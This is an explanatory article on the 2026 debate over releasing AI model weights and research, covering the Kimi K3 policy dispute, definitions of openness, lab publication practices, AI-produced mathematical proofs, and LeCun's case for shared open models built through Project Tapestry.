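# Open release of AI research and models, and who should govern AI: the positions of researchers and industry leaders

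## What is disputed, and what "open" means

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much of it to make public. Some want companies to publish their research and let anyone download the finished models. Others want the most capable models to stay on their developers' servers, where the developers can see how customers use them and shut out those who do harm. A second disagreement is about whether executives of AI companies or institutions that answer to the public should decide how society uses AI.

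Companies have moved both toward and away from open release. OpenAI started in 2015 with the mission of building open-source AI, but by 2020 it was withholding its GPT-3 model. Meta began letting outsiders download its Llama models in 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek gave away its reasoning model R1, and by mid-2026 Chinese companies led in downloadable models. In the second half of July 2026, that lead turned an argument about publishing into one about national policy.

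### The exchange of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model that writes text and code and interprets images. Moonshot put the model itself online by 27 July, as promised. The company conceded in *Kimi K3* (2026) that K3 still trailed the best closed American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding in blind comparisons on the evaluation site Arena, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The gap was wider in hacking skills. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, cited a joint American and British government assessment that put K3 closer to six months behind.

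Some officials in Washington had wanted to act against Chinese models before K3 existed. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked both that plan and a draft order that would have made American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. K3 revived the discussion, and senior officials weighed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology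 adviser, publicly accused Moonshot of copying Fable by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

On 24 July, twenty-five companies and organisations, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It defends open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. The letter does not mention China or Kimi K3. Its signatories asked American policymakers to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also asked policymakers to leave ordinary distillation alone and deal with unlawful copying through targeted legal and commercial measures. They granted that a developer loses control of weights after releasing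 them, but held that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

Early reports of who had signed the letter soon went out of date. On launch day, Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that OpenAI and Anthropic were missing. By the next day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that Google joined over the same weekend. Microsoft, which hosts the letter, counted more than 270 names by 3 August and later closed the list, which does not include Anthropic.

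Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would shield American AI companies from competition but do nothing about bad actors. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

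No ban followed. In August the White House settled on a framework under which companies may submit closed models for government review before release. The framework expressly exempts released open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described the question of Chinese models as far from resolved. Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had still not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. A Commerce Department rule in November covered chips, with new limits on selling them to data centres overseas, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Congress may go further. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely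 used across the American economy and that no American alternative could compete at the price and performance the market wants. Its first recommendation is to build one that can.

### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model is a long calculation. It turns text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights over many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until those probabilities fit the training data and the behaviour the developer wants. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines weights as the learned parameters that, combined with a model's architecture, turn an input into an output. The architecture is the plan of the calculation and often fits in a short program, while the weights contain nearly everything the model has learned.

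Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) reported on the day of its release that the download was 1.56 terabytes, small enough for a single hard drive. Anyone with that file and the code to run it has the model, but Moonshot recommends running it on a cluster of 64 or more specialised processors. Most people who use K3 will therefore do so on somebody else's machines. Unlike users of a closed model, they can choose among providers, and Willison found seven already selling access to K3 that day.

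Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights and changes how the model behaves. It usually takes far less data and computing power than the original training. A law firm can fine-tune a model on its own contracts, but someone else can fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, which is why much of the safety argument is about who can fine-tune a model.

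Distillation does not require access to a model's weights. The developer of a "student" model sends many questions to a "teacher" model, collects the answers and trains the student to reproduce them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to get a smaller one that runs faster and costs less. They can also do it to a competitor's model through the competitor's ordinary paid service, so keeping weights secret does not by itself stop others from copying much of what a model can do. As Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" unacceptable. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in the same week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's. Amodei and the letter's signatories do agree on the remedy, which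 is targeted measures against unlawful copying.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and sells or grants access through its own service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces the model processes), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and read every probability it computes. Making the weights downloadable is not enough, but the developer does not have to publish the training data.

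*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* (Open Source Initiative, 2024) carries over the freedoms of open-source software: anyone may use, study, modify and share the system. Publishing the source code is enough to allow this for software, but the Initiative concluded that modifying an AI system also requires the code that prepared the data, the code that ran the training, the resulting parameters, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. Many well-known "open" models do not meet this definition. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network that promotes open-source practice in organisations, listed Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral among those that do not, and OLMo and Pythia, two models from research groups, among those that do.

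The phrase "legally share" is also disputed. Some developers train on medical records or other material that they cannot legally republish, and the Initiative lets them describe such data in detail instead of releasing it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the label "fully open source" for systems that come with the complete training data, and notes that the Initiative's exception is still contested.

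Politicians and journalists seldom distinguish "open-source" from "open-weight". David Sacks, an outside White House adviser who champions open models, complained on 19 July that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate "their open-source competition". Most of that competition is only open-weight. Moonshot is more careful than its defenders, and Willison credited it with consistently using "open weight" in its own materials. Its licence for K3 would not qualify as open-source anyway, because a business that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year, counting its affiliates, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

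### Grades of release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, treats release as a spectrum with different risks and benefits at each point. The table below takes the three kinds of hosted access and their examples from that review, and adds research papers at one end and newer downloadable models at the other. One of these models is Qwen3.8-27B, which is much smaller than K3. Alibaba released the weights on 14 August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

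| What the developer makes available | Example | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| A research paper, without the model | Research by AE Studio and Anthropic on training methods that may make open-weight models safer, which Amodei cites in his reply | Check the reasoning and try the method on another model |
| Use through an app or website | Midjourney v7, an image generator | Type in requests and look at the results |
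| Access from the outsider's own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 | Build products on the model and test it with thousands of queries |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Adjust the model's behaviour within limits the developer sets |
| Weights, under a licence with conditions | Kimi K3 | Run, inspect and fine-tune the model on any machine, though large hosting businesses need Moonshot's agreement |
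| Weights, under a permissive licence | Qwen3.8-27B | The same, and sell the result without asking |
| Weights, training code and data | Apertus, from a Swiss consortium (2025) | Search the training data, retrace the training and build a similar model from scratch |

Releasing the weights is the largest step in the table, because it cannot be reversed. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse a request, keep a record of it, change the model or close an account. It can still release the weights later, but it then loses these controls permanently.

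Much of the disagreement over "openness" arises because people have different rows of the table in mind. A scientist who complains that AI has become secretive may want companies to publish papers again, or to release model weights. *How Open Must Language Models be* argues that the extra information companies publish about closed models does not generally make those models reliable objects of study. A security official who worries about open AI is probably thinking of K3's row and does not object to Apertus. The table also does not measure a model's capability, on which most of the danger depends. In his reply, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", so his disagreement with the letter's signatories concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

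### What to release, and who decides

How much to release is a separate question from who has the right to decide that, as well as the larger questions about how society uses AI. A person's answer to one does not determine their answer to the other, but the two are easy to confuse because the same few companies are at the centre of both.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer and one of the letter's first 25 signatories, told Axios on the day of K3's launch that the heads of American AI labs would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. His argument for openness reflects distrust of the executives' motives. Amodei runs a company that sells closed models, and he wants the government to have more say over them. The day after his reply, he was listed among 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies who had signed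 a different letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a few days after OpenAI had signed the letter in favour of open weights.

The two questions overlap in one way, because releasing a model changes who controls it. Moonshot's managers decided to release K3, and nobody outside the company had a vote. From 27 July, everyone with enough hardware to run K3 could decide what it does, including people whom no voter or regulator can hold accountable. If Moonshot had kept the weights private, its managers would have kept that power, subject to the law.

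## Publishing research findings

A published research finding is less immediately useful than a finished product such as K3, whose weights Moonshot put online. Readers of a paper learn how a method works or what an experiment found, but they still have to write the code, gather the data and pay for the computing. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, but only after years of work and heavy spending on computing power.

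A company can publish its findings without releasing the model, as OpenAI did in 2020 with a long technical paper on GPT-3. But nobody can take back published findings or released weights.

Open publication means making findings and methods public in enough detail for others to check and reuse them. This was normal at universities long before AI companies existed, and the companies adopted the practice as they hired academics. In 2017 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. He argued that companies allowed this because talented young researchers want to make a name for themselves and are easier to hire if they can publish.

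### The argument for publishing

Supporters of open publication usually argue first that research needs outside checking. People who have spent years on a result are badly placed to find mistakes in it, and so are their employers. In 2015 the mathematician László Babai announced a fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure. Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it 14 months later, as James McCallef recalled in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Babai repaired the argument within days. Helfgott could find the error only because he had the details, but publication does not guarantee that anyone competent will look, or look soon.

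Bostrom thought outside checking mattered more for safety than for performance. A developer soon finds out if its system performs badly, but gets much less feedback on whether the system is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. A laboratory can have a few outsiders check its work in confidence, but it then chooses the checkers, and everyone else has to take their word for it.

A second premise is that researchers build on each other's results and waste effort when they have to rediscover what a competitor already knows. The transformer is good evidence for this. The premise's implications depend on whether one laboratory chooses to publish more or a law or norm pushes all of them to. Such a law or norm would make it harder for companies to profit from their ideas, so they might spend less on research. Economists have long recognised this trade-off, and Bostrom concluded that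 the overall effect on progress was ambiguous. He was more confident that a laboratory speeds up progress when it voluntarily publishes more, especially if the work is theoretical, though he cited an economic model in which philanthropic research crowds out so much commercial research that growth slows.

Students and small groups also depend on published work, because they cannot repeat a large company's experiments. An algorithm costs almost nothing to share, and any number of people can use it at once. But publication does not provide computing power, so it helps small groups follow and contribute to research more than it helps them compete with large companies. In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, by running roughly 10,000 AI agents at a cost of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's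 historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A graduate student can read the proof, learn from it and extend it, but could not have paid for that search.

### Reasons to hold back

Some findings are dangerous in themselves. In late July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had spent $100,000 using Claude Mythos Preview to find cryptographic weaknesses (Willison, 2026, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Publishing such a weakness before anyone has fixed it can help attackers. Security researchers customarily warn whoever maintains the system before they publish. A laboratory could likewise review papers for possible harm before publishing them, which most respondents supported in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers.

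Concern about misuse justifies withholding particular findings more easily than it justifies general secrecy, though. Bostrom gave code for autonomous weapons as an example of what nobody should publish, but pointed out that basic AI research seldom has only one application. A better training method improves both medical and surveillance models, so withholding it delays both.

Companies also withhold findings to keep a commercial advantage. Outsiders have reason to accept this only if the prospect of an advantage leads to research that would not otherwise happen, and nobody has shown how much AI research depends on it. Companies do not always say whether they are withholding findings for commercial reasons or for safety. When a laboratory cites both, outsiders cannot tell how much it would publish if competition were not a concern.

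The remaining worry is that shared findings make developers race each other, and here Bostrom's paper is still the place to start.

### Short-term gains and long-term risks

Bostrom thought that in the near term "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable", because existing techniques would spread faster, more people would use them, and the economic benefits would probably outweigh the harms. He had doubts about openness later, when developers are close to building systems that match or surpass people at nearly everything. If they had all read the same papers and used the same code, they would differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them would be close to the leader.

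He gave two examples of why a close race is dangerous. In the first, a developer has a working system but needs another six months to build and test the means of controlling it. A developer with a two-year lead would have time to do this, but one with a two-month lead would lose its place, possibly to someone less careful. In the second, the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, and only a developer far ahead of the others could accept that disadvantage. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

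Bostrom thought openness might also bring in outside researchers who care more about safety than insiders do, and make it harder for a small group to monopolise AI. He did not conclude that laboratories should stop publishing. He thought developers should share safety techniques almost without reservation and be open about their goals and governance, since they can do so without revealing how to build a more capable system. His answer also depends on whose interests count. Faster progress matters a great deal to people alive now, who might not otherwise live to see the benefits. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations should worry more about avoiding a catastrophe, even if that delays the benefits.

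The paper contains no data, and its racing argument rests on the questionable assumption that the leader is ahead because of what it knows. If the leader is ahead because it owns more chips, hiding its methods does little to slow competitors. Competitors can also start racing without a published paper. Axios reported that OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September 2026, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work in response. Bostrom had anticipated something like this when he warned that openness about capabilities, not just methods, could worsen a race.

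He considered a compromise in which a laboratory publishes freely at first and stops when the dangerous stage approaches. Early findings would probably have spread by then anyway, so sharing them does little harm. But a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not really promised to share anything. OpenAI's history is the obvious case to check this objection against.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

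OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they would strongly encourage their researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The announcement divided people who worried about AI safety. The following summer, Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many feared a few people would end up controlling the most powerful systems, while others feared that openness would make AI less safe.

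The founders had already discussed becoming less open. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's research director Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and other founders about a blog post called *Should AI Be Open?* He thought it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building advanced AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime, at least for recruitment. OpenAI made the email public in 2024, during its dispute with Musk. By April 2018 a version of this view was official policy. OpenAI wrote in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its "traditional publishing", while research on safety and policy would become more important to share.

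OpenAI put the policy into practice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper about the model but released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, checking for harm as it went. This procedure is known as staged release.

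OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks with outside partners. Researchers at Cornell found that people rated the full model's text as only slightly more credible than the next largest version's. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for particular ideologies. OpenAI considered its own detector, which recognised the model's text about 95% of the time, too unreliable to use alone. When OpenAI released the full model, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

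This is weak evidence that the alarm was exaggerated, since much misuse of a text generator would leave no trace and only the smaller versions were available for most of the period. OpenAI's paper also made the delay less effective, because a laboratory that publishes its training method can limit access to a model only while training a copy is expensive. In August 2019 two graduate students from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, used the published description to train a model of the same size as OpenAI's for about $50,000 in cloud computing, and put it online.

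OpenAI also withheld the details of how it built GPT-4. Its technical report of March 2023 gave test results but left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever, by then chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's early openness had been a mistake: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He expected that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing powerful AI was unwise. He also said that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition for withholding the details. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4 at the time, so withholding them served both its commercial interest and its stated concern for safety.

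His change of mind is smaller than it sounds, given the 2016 email. In 2023 he publicly gave up a commitment that he had privately regarded as temporary. Bostrom saw this weakness in any openness that a laboratory can withdraw.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind kept publishing for longer than OpenAI, but it has also become more selective. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish at DeepMind. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The company could delay generative AI papers by six months if it considered them strategic. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher who told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer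 paper for general use now."

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including ones that contained sensitive information about its Gemini models or made Gemini look worse than its competitors. Blocking comparisons hinders outside checking more than the six-month embargo does, because outsiders can still check a late paper. If a laboratory publishes only the comparisons it wins, readers will get a false impression of its models even when every published result is correct.

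According to the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind answered that the new rules tell researchers early on what they will be able to publish, so that they do not waste effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. This is compatible with what the scientists described, since a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still leave out the few that competitors most want to read.

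For the same reason, a count of papers would be a poor measure of openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power and use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The group of companies and the questions changed between the two editions, so the drop does not necessarily mean that any one company disclosed less. The index also covers only disclosure about products, and does not measure how many research findings the laboratories withhold.

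Meta tightened its rules on publishing research in the autumn of 2025, while also growing more cautious about releasing models. Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that its Fundamental AI Research laboratory, FAIR, had to put its work through an additional review before publishing it. Some FAIR researchers felt that this limited their scientific freedom. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder and Meta's chief AI scientist, had considered stepping down that September, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. On 19 November he told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, Bloomberg reported in *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

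The publication rules were probably one of several reasons LeCun left Meta. He did not believe that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and he wanted to work on systems that learn from video and other data about the physical world. Meta had just made someone else chief scientist of its new superintelligence group. Former employees told Fortune (2025) that FAIR had been "dying a slow death" as Meta put commercial teams first, and in October the company cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun said at the VivaTech fair in Paris in 2026 that Meta had pulled FAIR into the short-term objectives of a new product laboratory, and that there was also talk of restricting publications. He said he bore no grudge. He now runs a company that competes with the laboratories he criticises for secrecy.

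### Published proofs from unreleased models

During 2026 the laboratories began to publish many mathematical results found by their own unreleased models. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, and the company published the proof with comments from mathematicians. These findings are fully public even though the models that produced them are closed.

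The most consequential example so far concerns the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of $n$ on-off switches satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. There are $2^n$ settings to try, so each added switch doubles the work. According to ETH, no method can do fundamentally better. For some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm would need about $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger, mostly to show that other problems are hard.

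On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Both proofs give an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, where the $O$ hides a fixed multiplier. Because $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, the exponent falls below $cn$ for any constant $c > 0$ when the puzzle is large enough.

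Outsiders can check the proofs without access to either model, because a proof's validity does not depend on who or what wrote it. Both companies also published versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the one described in the accompanying paper. Novaknown reported that Anthropic used other instances of the models that wrote its proof to make that comparison. But Anthropic kept the formal statement short so that people could read it themselves.

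In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider read the statement that OpenAI had checked and found that it correctly expresses the intended result. The running time in the statement is slightly slower than in the paper, but it still refutes ETH. He also worked out that the algorithm just tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which OpenAI had not mentioned. No computer could store a larger puzzle, so the result changes the theory but has no direct practical use, at least in OpenAI's version. Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, noticed that both Lean proofs measured time on an idealised machine, while the papers referred to an ordinary computer. By 6 November he had reported checks that closed this gap, though he used Claude to build them.

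The speed of the follow-up work is the best recent evidence that progress is cumulative. Lance Fortnow recorded in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that within two days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, and Bernardo Subercaseaux had drawn a further consequence about simulating one kind of theoretical computer on another. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) pointed readers to an even simpler refutation. None of these researchers needed permission from OpenAI or Anthropic, or a copy of the models, to do this work.

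Understanding the results has taken longer. The first draft of OpenAI's proof was "completely unreadable", according to an account in Science that Novaknown cited, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. Anthropic (2026) posted *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* on a site for mathematical papers, where the entry was labelled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". OpenAI recruited the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to examine its proof, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. They took no payment and signed no confidentiality agreement. In an open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, they asked colleagues to join in. At the end of November they were still planning a first virtual meeting.

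People outside the AI companies cannot check how the models found their results. Anthropic reported that its model found the faster algorithm on 16 October after producing 14 million tokens, or fragments of text, with no human input. Testing that claim would require running the same model on the same problem several times, which only Anthropic can do. Outsiders also do not know how often the models failed. When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in the summer, at a cost of less than 2,000 dollars each, Willison remarked that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. The ten proofs would look the same whether the model had solved ten problems out of twelve or ten out of a thousand, but its success rate would be very different. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* complained that nobody outside OpenAI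 even knew which version of its model had found the May result.

Publishing a finding without releasing the model is easiest in mathematics, because readers can check a proof themselves. In most AI research, the finding is about the model itself, for instance that a new training method makes it more honest. The model is part of the evidence, so readers who cannot run it have to trust the laboratory's measurements.

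Secrecy about a model can prevent outsiders from learning whether its proof drew on other people's work, as the Navier–Stokes result showed. OpenAI announced on 8 September that an internal model had proved that the equations can break down in finite time and had written the whole proof in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the problem for almost a year and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. They had done part of the work with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, into which they put their drafts. Buckmaster asked OpenAI when it had first given its model the problem. According to Buckmaster, whom Willison quoted, OpenAI eventually answered that it had done so in the past few days, after hearing about their work. Buckmaster also asked whether the model had trained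 on their sessions or had access to them. Lean can confirm that the proof is correct, but an outsider would need OpenAI's training data and usage records to answer that question.

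## Open models and the concentration of power

A company can publish a proof or a paper and still keep sole control of its model. Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025, wants companies to give up that control, mainly for political reasons. He explained why in a keynote at United Nations headquarters in New York on 23 June 2026, and Richardson (2026) summarised that day's talks on open-source AI in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*. LeCun usually says "open source", though most of his argument depends only on anyone being able to download and fine-tune a strong model.

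### LeCun's case for many assistants

LeCun did not number his premises. In the United Nations transcript, and in the tidier one that Belshaw (2026) published as *On the importance of Open Source AI*, they are roughly these:

1. AI assistants will soon supply or filter most of the information people receive.
2. Every AI system is biased.
3. A handful of companies on the American West Coast and in China own the best systems.
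4. Democracies and cultures need many different assistants, for the same reason that they need many newspapers.
5. Most countries cannot build a competitive model alone, so people will have that choice only if there is a shared open model that each country can adapt.

He concluded that governments should support open models, and that restricting them in the name of safety would itself endanger democracy.

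How soon AI assistants will supply most people's information depends on what they cost to run. LeCun observed that people already ask an assistant instead of looking for a primary source, and he expects people with smart glasses to do this constantly. He also described an experiment in which Indian farmers wore such glasses and asked about crop diseases, but said the cost of running the models would have to fall by a factor of 20 to 100 before this was practical for a large population. His argument can still hold if assistants spread more slowly, since a few assistants could shape public debate through the journalists, teachers and officials who use them.

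Almost everyone agrees that AI systems are biased, but some are more biased than others, and a closed company can let customers adjust its model. The difficulty is who decides what counts as neutral. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, cites a Trump administration order directing federal agencies to buy models that conform to the administration's own definitions of truth and neutrality. A customer abroad has no say in those definitions, but with the model's weights it could at least try to train the model differently.

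A few companies do own the very best systems. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated that they lagged behind closed ones by a little over four months. But open models also come from a small number of companies, many of them Chinese. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations that LeCun advises, acknowledged in April that open-weight models had widened access, but that the companies releasing them still made the core decisions about training data and objectives.

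The comparison with newspapers is weaker. Newspapers differ because each has its own reporters, editors and owners. A hundred assistants fine-tuned from one base model could resemble a hundred newspapers that print the same agency reports under different headlines. LeCun's own project has produced some evidence for this worry, though only from one early experiment. Further training on culturally specific material changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. The project is now trying to close this gap. Even if it succeeds, a government could adapt the same base model to spread propaganda and block the alternatives.

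LeCun's claim that *only* a shared open model will do is the easiest to attack. Switzerland's public consortium trained Apertus from scratch, and a government could also buy from several closed suppliers to avoid depending on one. LeCun objects that national models are good but not great, and that "people will just use the best system that's around". This is a fair objection, but it also applies to his own proposal. If people always choose the best system, they will ignore even a rich variety of open assistants unless they match the best closed ones. The organisers of his project accept this. The thesis of the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) is that "there is no meaningful sovereignty without frontier performance".

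He probably overstates how much people insist on the best model. He says himself that advice for farmers needs only fairly small models, some of which can run locally. For uses like these, people may well choose an assistant that speaks their language over a more capable one that doesn't.

### The printing press

LeCun told the UN audience that limiting access to AI for security reasons was like limiting the printing press in the 15th century, and called such limits "medieval obscurantism". A few days earlier, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, he had made the same comparison about the United States blocking foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models, which TechCentral.ie reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said.

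The comparison works best when people use a model as they would use a library. But unlike a book, an AI agent can carry out instructions by writing a program and running it. LeCun thinks that today's models almost never provide information missing from textbooks, except in coding and mathematics, where he grants that they can invent new things. Breaking into computers is largely a matter of coding, and there he relies on a separate claim, that defenders with the same tools will be better and more numerous than attackers.

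LeCun also treats easy access to information as decisive in one half of his argument and unimportant in the other. He argues that assistants threaten democracy because people no longer go to libraries, but that they are little help to a would-be poisoner because the recipe is already in the library. Both claims can be true if a determined criminal will make an effort that an ordinary voter will not. His argument depends on this assumption, which is less plausible for criminals who are lazy or unskilled.

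### How Project Tapestry works

LeCun wants countries to build the shared model together. He tried to interest Meta's leadership in the idea, but that "didn't quite fly". In April 2026 the AI Alliance launched the effort as Project Tapestry, with LeCun as its chief science adviser.

Wampler (2026), an IBM engineer who helps lead Tapestry's design, explained federated learning in *Consortium Training* using the example of phones that recognise their owner's face. The manufacturer sends a model to each phone, the phone trains it on photographs of the owner's face, and only the changes to the model go back, so the photographs stay on the phone. Tapestry applies this technique to a much smaller number of large institutions with very different hardware.

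Each round starts with a base model, whose weights can be written as one long list of numbers, $\theta$. Every partner receives a copy and trains it on its own data, using its own computers. Partner $i$ ends up with slightly different weights, $\theta_i$, and sends back the difference, $\Delta_i = \theta_i - \theta$. The simplest way to combine these updates is a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_i w_i \Delta_i$$

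The shares $w_i$ add up to 1 and determine how much each partner's update counts. The partners then receive the new base model and repeat the cycle. Any partner can also fine-tune the base into a model that it owns and need not share.

Wampler told the first workshop, in Paris in May, that besides averaging, the project needs people to review updates, a record of who contributed what, and a way to undo a single contribution. Christopher Nguyễn, the chief architect, wants to prevent what he calls capture: "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you." He thinks the technical design has to prevent capture, because a contract or policy can change. But somebody still has to set the shares and approve the updates. The AI Alliance plans to give that authority to a board of representatives from the major contributors, which may leave small contributors with little influence.

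Keeping data at home does not make it perfectly private, because an update computed from the data can reveal some of it. The technical site for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* lists analyzing such leaks among the tasks of the project's security group. The site also describes starting from another developer's open-weight model and moving to the consortium's own base model once it has enough data and computing power. Until then, the partners inherit the original developer's choices.

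The first results came on 1 September. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data. The Indian partner was BharatGen, a publicly funded national programme, and the Australian partner was Monash University. Halving the number of merges while keeping total training the same made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more processors and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Training continued when a site lost its connection.

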